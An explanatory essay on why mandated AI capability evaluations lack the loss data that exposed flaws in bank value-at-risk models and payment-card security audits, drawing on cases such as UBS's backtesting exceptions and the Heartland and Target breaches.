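# Why mandated AI capability evaluations lack the loss data that discredited earlier compliance methods

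## What makes a safety test correctable by experience?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, mainly whether it could help cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Some laws now require these evaluations or rely on them.

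Other industries have relied on safety tests for longer. Banks calculate how much their traders could lose in a day, and shops that take payment cards undergo audits of their computer security. Regulators, firms and critics could check these methods against actual trading losses and thefts of card data. *Loss data* is a record of the harms that occurred, complete enough to compare with what a test or model had predicted. Nobody has loss data for the catastrophes that AI evaluations are meant to warn of.

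### Three tests and what hangs on them

The card audit checks whether a business meets the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies require of firms that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has twelve principal requirements, among them firewalls, encryption, access controls and staff policies. Under Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*, a merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year needs an annual assessment that ends in a Report on Compliance. The person who signs it off may be a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm approved by the Council, an internal assessor or, in most places, an executive of the merchant. Smaller merchants can usually fill in a questionnaire instead. The report or questionnaire goes to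 the merchant's acquiring bank, which handles its card payments and decides whether to accept the merchant as compliant or make it fix what is missing.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects a portfolio to exceed only with a stated probability. If the one-day VaR at 1% is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the international standard for banks that use their own models, a risk control unit separate from the traders reports every day on how the bank's exposure compares with its trading limits. Managers with the authority to cut a trader's positions review those reports. The models also help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses, and the bank's supervisor must approve them first. The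 present rules calculate that capital from a related measure, the average of the losses beyond VaR, but supervisors still use VaR to check the models.

In a capability evaluation, the developer's staff or outside evaluators give a model tasks, such as exploiting flaws in software, and record how well it does. The result is a score, or a finding that the model can or cannot do something. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use these results to determine whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back the model. Outside evaluators are not always fully independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and might be able to veto the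 publication of bad results.

### Following a procedure and predicting an outcome

A card-security assessor examines documents and settings, observes people and systems at work, and interviews staff. One requirement is that a firm's policies on network security be documented, up to date, in use and known to the people they affect. The assessor reads the policies, talks to the staff and records whether the requirement is in place. Whether that finding is correct depends on the firm's practices at the time of the assessment, not on whether a theft happens later. The standard rests on a belief that firms that meet it are safer, but the assessor's report doesn't estimate how likely a theft is.

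So a theft that follows a clean report is hard to interpret. The assessor may have been wrong about some control, or the merchant may have let it lapse after the assessment. The theft is evidence against the standard itself only if the thieves got in while every requirement was in place.

Banks face checks on both procedure and results. The Basel rules call for a yearly independent review of procedure, covering the risk model's documentation, its data sources and the organisation of the risk unit. They also call for *backtesting*, which means comparing the model's past predictions with what then happened. If a bank kept excellent records on a model whose VaR figure proved too low every other week, only the backtest would reveal the problem.

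An auditor could likewise confirm that an AI developer ran the promised evaluations on the right model and reported the scores accurately, even if those scores had little to do with danger. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability assessments measure what models can do and not risk directly, and they list the link from results to real-world harm among the field's unsolved problems. It is therefore much easier to enforce a legal duty to run evaluations than a duty to run evaluations that predict harm.

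### Five conditions for learning from losses

Losses can correct a safety test only if someone can compare them with the test's predictions, see what went wrong and act on it. This requires five feedback conditions: a stated prediction, frequent outcomes, an independent record, a traceable link between prediction and outcome, and someone obliged to change the test. Backtesting meets all five, at least on paper, so it is the clearest example of what each condition does.

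The *stated prediction* has to be definite enough for some result to count against it. A prediction that a portfolio will lose more than $10 million on 1% of trading days meets this condition because it gives both an amount and a frequency, whereas a statement that the portfolio is "prudently managed" is compatible with any result.

*Frequent outcomes* matter because even an accurate VaR model has bad days, so one bad day proves nothing. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which first set out the method for supervisors, has them count "exceptions", the days on which the loss was larger than VaR, over about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three. If a supervisor distrusts any model with five or more, then by the Committee's figures an accurate model would be distrusted 10.8% of the time, and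 a model that really covers only 97% of days would pass 12.8% of the time. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 97% model's VaR figure is about a fifth too low. A model that covers 98% of days would pass 43.9% of the time, so even a year of daily results leaves considerable doubt. Ten days of results would be nearly useless, since the accurate model would show no exceptions about 90% of the time and the 97% model about 74%.

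An *independent record* is one that is created regardless of what the test predicted, preferably beyond the control of anyone with a stake in the result. A bank's profits and losses are one example, because the bank has to calculate them for reasons unrelated to its risk model. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* counts a day as an exception if that day's result or VaR is missing, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing the figures.

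Without a *traceable link*, a loss shows that something went wrong but not that the test was at fault. The 1996 framework calls for exceptions to be sorted by cause. For example, an overseas office may have reported its positions incorrectly, a computer may be dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225, or the model may treat some instrument too crudely. Markets may have moved more than anyone had reason to expect. Traders may also have changed their positions during the day, which VaR is not designed to capture. To separate the effect of these trades from the other causes, banks compare VaR with both their actual profit or loss and the profit or loss they would have had if they had left the previous evening's positions alone. They must also write down an explanation for every exception.

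Finally, *someone must be obliged to change the test*, because the people who run it may prefer to explain the losses away. Under the 1996 framework, a bank with five to nine exceptions in the year had to persuade its supervisor that the model was sound or, as a rule, accept a higher capital requirement. At ten, the supervisor was to raise the requirement automatically and make the bank start improving the model at once. The current rules keep those thresholds and add one for individual trading desks. A desk with more than twelve exceptions in a year can no longer use its model to calculate capital. Responsibility is more divided in card security. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC* (2013), the Council manages the standard and trains assessors but does not enforce compliance, and each card company runs its own validation programme. The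 Council therefore writes the requirements but is not the body that receives the evidence of how merchants fare under them.

### A claim that meets an outcome every day, and one that may never meet any

For the $10 million portfolio, the bank records its VaR on Monday evening. By Tuesday evening it knows whether it lost more than that figure, and on Wednesday it gets another result. The VaR is a claim about how often losses will exceed the figure, so no single day can settle whether it is right, but every day provides evidence. Days without such a loss count as much as days with one.

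Market losses can show that a VaR model is wrong. Events can disprove the claim that a particular AI model gives no serious help towards a mass-casualty weapon only if someone wants such a weapon, has access to the model, and uses it in an attempt that gets far enough for others to notice. Investigators must then discover that the person used the model and establish that it supplied something the person could not easily have found elsewhere. If any of these steps fails, the claim goes untested. Hardly anyone tries to build such weapons, so a year without an attack is almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

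The contrast is less clean than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that the Basel rules require banks to backtest VaR at the 1% level, and also at the 2.5% level for individual trading desks, but not at any rarer level. Backtesting offers little help with losses that come once in several decades, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires separate stress tests for low-probability events, in which banks work through imagined scenarios or replay past crises such as the 1987 crash. A bank's belief that it would survive the next great crash is hard to test against experience, somewhat like the claim about the weapon.

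The other reason is that a capability claim can turn out wrong without anyone being harmed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in one class. Another team then gave the same model better supporting tools, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A better test was enough to show that the first had failed to draw out what the model could do.

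Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since further training, better tools or a new way of prompting might always bring out a capability that testing missed. They allow that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at finding its dangerous uses. Even a test that revealed everything a model can do would not show how often those abilities would lead to harm, the question that loss data used to help answer. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions of the same kind, but attackers do not draw their tasks from a standard set.

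### False alarms and missed dangers

A safety test can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning when there is no danger, as when an evaluation leads a developer to hold back a model that would have done no serious harm. A *missed danger* is a passing result when the danger is real.

Losses can reveal the dangers an evaluation missed, but not its false alarms. If an evaluation clears a model that then helps someone cause a disaster, the disaster may be evidence against the evaluation. If the evaluation raises an alarm and the developer holds the model back, the model causes no disaster, whether or not it was dangerous. No one can tell from the lack of a disaster whether the precaution was needless or saved many lives. The developer can see what the delay cost it in sales, but that amount is the same whether or not the warning was right.

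VaR partly avoids this difficulty because a bank records every trading day, not only the disastrous ones. An accurate model goes a whole year without an exception about 8% of the time, and two years in a row less than 1% of the time, so a long run without exceptions suggests that the VaR figure is too high. The 1996 framework did not penalize such a run, presumably because an overcautious bank already has to hold extra capital. An AI developer that withholds a model has no comparable record of ordinary days with that model in use.

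Mandated AI evaluations raise two questions. The first is which of the five conditions they fail to meet, and whether this is due to the nature of catastrophes or only because nobody has yet built the means to meet them. The second is whether something else could take the place of losses, such as reports of near misses, tests whose tasks the developer has never seen, controlled experiments, or forecasts that someone later scores. The older methods are a fair standard of comparison only to the extent that losses did correct them, which also needs checking.

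## What did trading losses show about value-at-risk?

Banks with their own value-at-risk (VaR) models have had to check them against daily trading results since the late 1990s. The results revealed serious errors, but regulators acted on them only after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Signs of one error had appeared in the daily results for years. At UBS, one of the banks hit hardest, the largest mortgage losses came from positions that staff had regarded as adding nothing to VaR.

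### How the 1996 backtest works

Under the 1996 framework of the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank counted its exceptions every quarter. These were the days in the latest twelve months on which it lost more than its value-at-risk (VaR). The capital rules then used a ten-day VaR, but the Committee based the test on one day because a large trading bank's positions change so much in ten days that comparing its losses with a ten-day VaR would mean little.

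The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank must hold. In 1996 the basic requirement was three times VaR, and exceptions raised that multiplier. The last column below shows the capital requirement for a bank with a ten-day VaR of $30 million.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | $90 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $102 million |
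| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $105 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $109.5 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $112.5 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $115.5 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $120 million |

The Committee meant the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days mean that the model covered losses on 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, so the multiplier has to rise by about 14%, from 3 to roughly 3.4. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, and the Committee took this into account when it chose the increases.

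It used three zones because no single threshold works well. Supervisors with only one threshold would either reject many accurate models or accept many bad ones, as the Committee's own error rates show:

| Supervisor rejects a model at | Accurate model (99% coverage) rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 96% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
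| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

A supervisor who waited for seven exceptions would rarely reject an accurate model, but 37.5% of the time would accept a model with 97% coverage, which produces three times as many exceptions as it should. At ten exceptions, where the full increase becomes automatic, the same model would avoid the increase in nearly four years out of five. The Committee conceded that the test had limited power to tell good models from bad, but still preferred it to a standard based on judgment alone.

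These error rates assume that exceptions are independent, so an exception on Monday makes one on Tuesday no more likely. A model that adapts too slowly to turbulent markets breaks this assumption because its exceptions cluster. A simple count treats five exceptions in one week the same as five spread over a year.

### Too few exceptions, then too many

Large US banks had slow models of this kind. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five of these banks, using the daily VaR figures and trading results the banks had given the Federal Reserve. The data begin in the early 2000s for all but one bank. O'Brien and Szerszen dated the start of the crisis to June 2007, roughly when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse.

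Before that month the banks had almost no exceptions. Their average VaR was about twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days, so the models greatly overstated everyday risk. In the crisis the models understated risk. Three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and their average VaR was between 40% and 70% of the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. The other two had exceptions on 5% and 10% of days, and their average VaR was no more than 30% of the corresponding loss.

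The average over the whole period hid both errors. At four of the five banks, the share of days with an exception did not differ significantly from the intended 1%, because the quiet years offset the crisis. The errors showed in the timing of the exceptions, almost all of which fell in the crisis.

Three of the banks used standard *historical simulation*. In this method, a bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, then finds the loss that was exceeded on only 1% of those days. The five banks used between one and five years of market history and added new data about a month late on average. When markets became volatile in 2007, the banks' VaR took months to reflect the change, while their trading results were swinging from day to day.

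O'Brien and Szerszen also asked whether a more accurate forecast had been possible. They built several alternatives from nothing but each bank's past trading results. The most accurate used a standard statistical method called GARCH, which estimates the next day's volatility from recent volatility:

σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂ε²ₜ₋₁

Here σ²ₜ is the variance expected on day t, εₜ₋₁ is the gap between the previous day's result and the expected one, and the b's are constants estimated from the data. A large gap therefore raises the next day's VaR. Before the crisis, this method produced exceptions on 0.9% of days, averaged across four of the banks. During the crisis it produced too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own models did, and its exceptions did not cluster.

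So the trading record was good enough to improve the forecast as well as to find fault with it. But the GARCH method can't identify which positions a bank's risk comes from, which a risk manager needs to know. It also overreacted to single large losses, and at the three better banks the official VaR still predicted the next day's volatility better.

O'Brien and Szerszen recall that Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same pattern in 2002 at six large US banks. Those banks' VaR figures were too high between 1998 and 2000, except during a cluster of losses that exceeded VaR after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Researchers had published evidence of the weakness five years before the crisis, but the backtest gave banks no reason to correct it because it did not penalize a VaR that was too high.

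### UBS: from no exceptions to fifty

The Swiss bank UBS had the same reversal on a larger scale. UBS reported 50 exceptions for 2008 and 29 for 2007 in its 2008 annual report. An accurate model would have produced two or three a year. Sixteen of the 29 came in the third quarter of 2007 and were the bank's first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a news report on the trade site Risk.net.

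That phrase leaves some doubt about whether 1998 is included. If UBS had no exceptions that year either, its clean record ran from 1998 to 2006, or about 2,250 trading days. An accurate model should have produced about 22 exceptions in that time. Such a model has a 99% chance of no exception on any one day, so its chance of none in 2,250 days is 0.99^2250, or about 1 in 6.6 billion. Without 1998, the run is about 2,000 days and the chance is about 1 in 540 million.

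This calculation assumes a 1% risk of an exception every day, whatever the state of the markets. A model that was right only on average, with too few exceptions in calm markets and too many in rough ones, could easily have gone longer without one. But such a model is wrong most of the time, and it understates the risk in rough markets, when the bank most needs to know it.

UBS nevertheless stayed in the green zone for all those years, because the 1996 test penalised banks only for too many exceptions and covered only the previous twelve months. A single year without exceptions was unremarkable. Under an accurate model, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 1,900, but no one was required to assess the years together.

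A long period without losses beyond the value-at-risk estimate is a kind of warning, even if the bank holds ample capital in the meantime. It means the estimate is not falling with the bank's risk in calm markets, and it may be just as slow to rise when risk increases.

Fee income may also explain a clean record. Trading desks earn fees, commissions and interest, but VaR covers only their positions. Suppose a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $12 million on its positions and earns $3 million in fees on the same day. If it includes the fees in its result, it reports a loss of $9 million and no exception. The Committee warned in 1996 that fees could mask a faulty model in this way, but it let national supervisors choose which measure of profit and loss to emphasise. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute at least part of the low exception counts at US banks to fees and similar income. Since 2013,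 the banks under the new market-risk rules have had to exclude such income from the comparison.

Fees may not explain the quiet years at UBS, though, because UBS stated in its 2008 report that its backtesting results excluded fees, commissions and estimated revenue from trades made during the day. If it also excluded these in earlier years, its VaR was too high for calm markets. A likely cause is that UBS calculated VaR from five years of market history. Turbulent days from several years back can keep such a VaR high long after markets have settled, and UBS said the long history made the model slow to react when volatility rose.

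The penalty for exceptions was weak. Under the 1996 scale, ten exceptions raised a bank's capital requirement by one third, and 29 or 50 raised it no further. The stated purpose of the increase was to restore the 99% standard, but it could not do so alone. At the best of the five US banks, the average VaR in the crisis was about 70% of what it should have been, and a one-third increase would have brought it to 93%. At the two worst banks, it would have reached 40% at most. The basic multiplier of three gave the banks some further protection, and a supervisor could also forbid a bank to use its model.

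The rules also gave banks a respectable way to explain exceptions. UBS attributed its exceptions mainly to extreme market movements and to hedges that no longer moved in step with the positions they were meant to protect. In 1996 the Committee had listed both causes under bad luck and unexpected markets rather than under faults in the model. It had added that a period of high volatility did not necessarily mean that a bank should redesign its model. UBS conceded that the exceptions showed the limits of VaR, and in 2008 it changed its model to treat credit risk in more detail, but at the end of that year it was still using five years of historical data.

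### The losses that the model hardly measured

UBS lost far more on securities tied to US mortgages and other consumer debt, writing them down by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Roughly $21.7 billion of that came from "super senior" CDOs, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the report of an inquiry by Switzerland's bank regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools debts, in this case mostly securities backed by US mortgages, and divides the right to the payments into layers. The super senior layer is paid first, and rating agencies gave it their top grade, AAA. UBS put together CDOs for investors and kept the super senior layers, which paid too little interest to sell easily. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began.

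These positions were in the trading book, the part of a bank's holdings to which VaR applied. But the staff who managed and monitored them regarded them as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the bank's total VaR. The staff relied heavily on the AAA rating, which also shaped the bank's risk measures, although a CDO can lose value much more suddenly than a government or company bond with the same rating. UBS had also bought protection against losses on many of the CDOs, and its reports to senior managers left out positions that counted as hedged. Some of that protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.

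UBS limited trading mainly by VaR, and most business lines had no cap on the total size of their holdings. Positions that added nothing to VaR could therefore keep growing, and the CDO holdings did grow in the first half of 2007. In May of that year, the managers responsible still expected to expand the business and to need much higher VaR limits. Meanwhile, the bank's own research analysts were publishing signs of trouble in the subprime market, though even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses.

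Backtesting could not have revealed the problem before the crisis. While prices held steady, the CDOs caused no losses, so a model that assigned them no risk and one that assigned them a great deal would both have recorded no exceptions. Once prices fell, counting exceptions was still a poor guide, because a loss of a hundred times VaR counts as one exception, just as a loss slightly above VaR does. In 1996 the Committee did tell supervisors to consider the size of losses, but only as a matter of judgment.

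On 1 January 2008 UBS took the subprime positions and super senior CDOs out of its VaR and limited their volume directly. The 50 exceptions of 2008 therefore came from the rest of its trading book. This and other changes to the model also made the VaR figures hard to compare over time. The bank's average one-day regulatory VaR fell from 159 million Swiss francs in 2007 to 133 million in 2008, the worst year of the crisis.

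Stress tests should have caught what VaR missed, but UBS had also based them on recent experience. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, another Risk.net report, says both the VaR figures and the stress tests rested on five years of "relatively positive growth". The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic. To establish this and learn how the CDOs had dropped out of the risk reports, the Commission had to make UBS investigate itself and then question the people responsible. The daily record of exceptions could not have explained the losses that prompted the inquiry.

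Exceptions were no better at showing which banks were in danger. In the third quarter of 2007 Lehman Brothers reported three exceptions at the 95% level, about what an accurate model should produce in three months. A year later it went bankrupt. *Exceptions to the rule*, also from Risk.net, says the crisis showed that exceptions cannot be used to predict a bank's failure, though regulators had traditionally seen them as an early warning of weak models. VaR covers price changes in trading positions, but a bank can also fail because its lenders stop financing it.

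### What regulators changed and what they kept

The Basel Committee's first fix, in 2009, was *stressed VaR*. Banks had to calculate VaR a second time for the same positions, using market data from a year of severe stress such as 2007–2008, and hold capital against both figures. A few calm years could no longer lower the whole requirement, but the stressed figure was still based on a past crisis. For most securitised debt, including CDOs, the Committee replaced the banks' models with fixed capital charges.

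A larger reform, adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019, based capital on *expected shortfall* instead of VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, here the worst 2.5%. A 99% VaR of $10 million stays the same whether losses on the remaining 1% of days are $11 million or $11 billion, while expected shortfall rises with them. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. The change therefore matters most when extreme losses are much larger than a normal distribution implies.

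But that is also when expected shortfall is hardest to estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated a version of it from the banks' past results. Their estimate was reasonably close to the average loss beyond VaR before the crisis but too low during it. Few days are bad enough to enter the average, so checking the estimate takes more data than checking VaR.

Another part of the reform deals more directly with positions that a model overlooks. Each trading desk must compare the daily profit or loss implied by its risk model with the figure from the full pricing models the bank uses to value its positions. If the risk model leaves out an important source of gains and losses, the two figures should differ noticeably over time, even in a year without a crisis. The check works only if the pricing models are sound.

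The Committee first set these rules to start in 2019, then moved the date to 2022 and later to 2023, and the European Union has repeatedly postponed its own version. US regulators proposed theirs in 2023 and issued a new proposal in March 2026. The largest US banks were still waiting for a final rule more than eighteen years after UBS's run of exceptions began.

The losses discredited some uses of VaR more than VaR itself. After 2008 it was hard to argue that a few calm years of data could measure the risk of a crisis, or that a clean backtest meant a safe bank. VaR did better as a daily measure of ordinary trading risk. At three of the five US banks, it kept tracking the next day's volatility during the crisis, although its estimates were too low. Banks still use it to set trading limits, and supervisors still use it to check models. The backtest is also still one-sided, so a bank that went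 ten years without an exception today would again face no penalty.

US regulators also had broader expectations for all the models banks use, including those for trading and lending. Guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and to compare its output with actual outcomes, for example by backtesting. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. Both versions cover the models banks use in their own business, not AI developers' tests for dangerous capabilities.

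## What did data breaches show about payment-card security audits?

A bank can compare its value-at-risk figure with each day's losses, whereas a card-security audit gives only a verdict on whether a firm meets the card companies' standard, PCI DSS. Thefts of card data could still have tested these verdicts, because some of the largest hit firms that had passed an audit weeks or months before. But the card companies regularly concluded afterwards that the firm had not met the standard at the time of the breach. Those conclusions may often have been right, but they meant that hardly any theft could be used as evidence against the standard.

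### What a yearly pass covers

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB enforce the standard, and they also created and run the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes it. At a US House subcommittee hearing on the standard in March 2009, chairwoman Yvette Clarke said that the Council updated it every two years, and only by unanimous consent (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010). She said compliance cost the largest merchants up to $18 million a year.

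Visa's *PCI DSS compliance information* requires larger service providers, which handle card data for other firms, to prove their compliance every 12 months. According to Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017), a pass means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during an assessment that typically takes a week or two. Verizon, a telecoms company, sells both these assessments and data-breach investigations, so it has figures on both.

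Its report gives the example of a firm that keeps card data on a separate part of its network. An assessor can correctly record that the separation is in place. If staff later connect a new branch or install a Wi-Fi router without checking that the separation still holds, thieves may be able to reach the card data months before the certificate expires.

Companies pay the assessors who audit them. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (*Star Tribune*, 2014) cites a former employee of Trustwave, the largest assessor, who said he had done about one assessment a week and routinely saw errors in the company's reports. He said someone with a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by completing as many assessments as possible. A lawyer who specialises in data breaches said most assessors' contracts limit their liability. Trustwave declined to comment. If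 these accounts are right, its assessors stood to gain more by working quickly than they would lose by making a mistake.

### Three firms that passed

Heartland Payment Systems, one of the largest US card processors, passed Trustwave's assessment in April 2008. Within about two months, thieves were inside its payment system, from which they took nearly 130 million records. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant*, by the blogger Dissent (2009), reproduces a statement in which Heartland dated the intrusion to May. The company said it had passed in each of the past five years and had changed nothing significant between the April assessment and the intrusion.

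Heartland announced the theft in January 2009, and by March Visa had taken it off the published list of compliant firms. *Heartland's annual report to SEC reveals more investigations* (Dissent, 2009) quotes the company as saying that Visa's other planned measures included fines and two years of probation. Computerworld reported that Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said the theft would not have happened if Heartland had stayed compliant. But Visa did not say publicly which requirements Heartland had failed. Heartland passed a new assessment on 30 April and, according to Electronic Payments International, returned to the Visa and Mastercard lists.

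Bob Carr, the chief executive of Heartland Payment Systems, partly blamed the assessor, Trustwave. He told the *Star Tribune* that its report was full of "glaring errors" and had missed an entire data centre. However, he did not think a correct assessment would have prevented the theft. According to Heartland's amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*, the thieves' software collected card data as it passed unencrypted through the company's system, and the industry's guidelines did not require encryption at that stage.

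Visa blamed a lapse by Heartland, Carr described a careless assessor, and Heartland's filing suggested a weakness in the standard. All three could be true, because the thieves had to plant their software before they could collect anything, and the standard's other requirements might have stopped them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and each party had a financial reason to prefer its own.

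The retailer Target was also breached after passing an audit. Its chief financial officer told the US Senate that Trustwave had certified the company on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*). An intruder used a supplier's login details to enter Target's network and put malicious software on its cash registers. The theft of card data began on 27 November, less than ten weeks after the certification, and affected about 40 million accounts.

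An investigator working for the card networks then claimed that Target had not been compliant at the time. A good deal of money depended on this claim. Target told investors in its quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2014) that it could be liable to the card networks only if a court found, among other things, that non-compliance had contributed to the breach. Target planned to dispute the networks' claims but expected to settle.

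According to Clarke's statement at the House hearing, the supermarket chain Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate the next day, while the intrusion was still under way. A lapse after the assessment can't explain this breach, so either the assessment missed something that the standard forbids, or the thieves got in through something that the standard allowed.

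### What Verizon's figures measure

Verizon published several figures on compliance among breached firms, and they seem to conflict until one looks at what each counts.

| Finding | Firms counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 21% of breached firms had passed | Verizon's own breach cases from 2009 | The last yearly assessment before the breach |
| Breached firms were 50% less likely to be compliant | Breach cases, set against about 200 ordinary assessments from 2008 and 2009 | Compliance after a breach, compared with compliance at other clients |
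| No breached firm was fully compliant | Nearly 300 breaches from 2010 to 2016 | Compliance at the time of the breach, as judged afterwards |

A firm like Target would count as having passed in the 21% figure and as non-compliant in the 2010–2016 figure. This explains how about a fifth of breached firms could have passed their last assessment while later investigations found no compliant firm.

The 21% also rests on few cases. According to Digital Transactions' *Study*, a trade news report, Verizon's 2010 data covered 141 breaches, but the compliance figures included only Verizon's own clients. Verizon had investigated 57 of the breaches, so the 21% represents at most about 12 firms.

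The claim that breached firms were 50% less likely to be compliant compares them with clients that were still working towards a pass, according to *Verizon 2010 PCI Compliance Report* (2010), a blog post by the security company Qualys. Qualys took the claim to suggest that firms with a pass were less likely to suffer a breach, but the comparison concerns the state of firms' security, not the value of a certificate. *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study* (Dissent, 2010) reports that 22% of Verizon's clients were compliant when an assessor first examined them. If Verizon used this share as its baseline, about 11% of the breached firms were compliant.

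To learn whether passing an audit predicts safety, researchers need to know how many firms passed and had no breach. The invented figures below describe an industry of 10,000 firms in which thieves break into 100. As in Verizon's 2010 figure, 21% of the breached firms had passed.

| Invented example | Audit result | Breached | Not breached | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms pass | Passed | 21 | 2,079 | 1.0% |
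| | Failed | 79 | 7,821 | 1.0% |
| Most firms pass | Passed | 21 | 6,979 | 0.3% |
| | Failed | 79 | 2,921 | 2.6% |

Consider two hypothetical industries, each with 100 breached firms, of which 21 had passed the audit and 79 had failed. If 21% of all firms in an industry pass, the audit is useless for predicting breaches, because firms that pass are breached as often as firms that fail. If about 70% pass, firms that fail are almost nine times as likely to be breached. A study of only the breached firms could not distinguish the two industries.

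It isn't clear which of the two the real industry resembled. The share of clients that were compliant when first examined (22%) is close to the share of breached firms that had passed (21%), which looks bad for the audit. But assessors recorded the 22% before clients had repaired the faults found, so the share that eventually passed must have been higher, perhaps much higher. Even complete figures would not prove that the audit prevents thefts, because firms that pass may also spend more on security of every kind.

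The same problem affects the case against Trustwave. The *Star Tribune* counted at least seven firms, including Target, that suffered breaches after Trustwave had passed them. But Trustwave had done thousands of audits, and no known breach followed most of them. If 1.5% of firms suffer a breach each year and the audit predicts nothing, one would expect 15 of every 1,000 firms that passed to suffer a breach that year, even if the assessors were careful. Visa and Mastercard could have compared Trustwave's record with those of its competitors, but they kept secret which assessor had checked which merchant.

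### Judging compliance again after the breach

The Council argued that a fully compliant firm cannot suffer a breach, so any firm that suffered one could not have been fully compliant. The technology journalist Vijayan (2015) called this argument circular but thought Verizon's findings gave it some support.

Reclassifying firms as non-compliant after a breach can make a useless audit look perfect. In the invented industry where few firms pass, 21 of the firms that passed were later breached. If investigators find some fault at each of them, all 21 are now counted as non-compliant. None of the 2,079 firms still counted as compliant has then suffered a breach, compared with 1.3% of the rest.

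Verizon found no compliant firms among nearly 300 that had been breached, which is suspicious. The share of its assessed clients that were fully compliant rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016. Even if only 11.1% of firms were compliant, and compliance prevented four breaches in five, about seven of the 300 breached firms should have been compliant. The chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. Lapses between assessments would lower the expected number, but the higher compliance rates of later years would raise it. Verizon says that security controls are seldom 100% effective. Either compliance protects firms far better than Verizon claims, or the investigators judged breached firms more strictly than assessors judge others.

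Investigators can judge a breached firm more strictly without being dishonest. They know that thieves got in, can trace what the thieves did, and work through a standard with more than 200 specific rules. Some of the rules leave room for opinion, and the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told Vijayan that many compliance decisions depend on the assessor. The card networks also have a stake in the result, though Visa does accept that a compliant firm can be breached. Under its *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the firm was non-compliant before or during the breach.

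Verizon compared ordinary assessments of some firms with post-breach investigations of others. A fair test would instead have the same investigators examine firms with and without a breach, ideally without telling them which firms had been breached. It would also keep each firm's original audit result on record, whatever the investigators later found.

The industry replied that lapses in compliance explained the breaches, and it had evidence for this besides the re-judging. *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* (Weiss, 2015) reports that Simonetti, a Verizon director, said less than a third of firms were still compliant six months after passing. Two years later, Verizon reported that nearly half lapsed within a year. Firms often failed at routine maintenance, such as installing software updates and testing their own defences.

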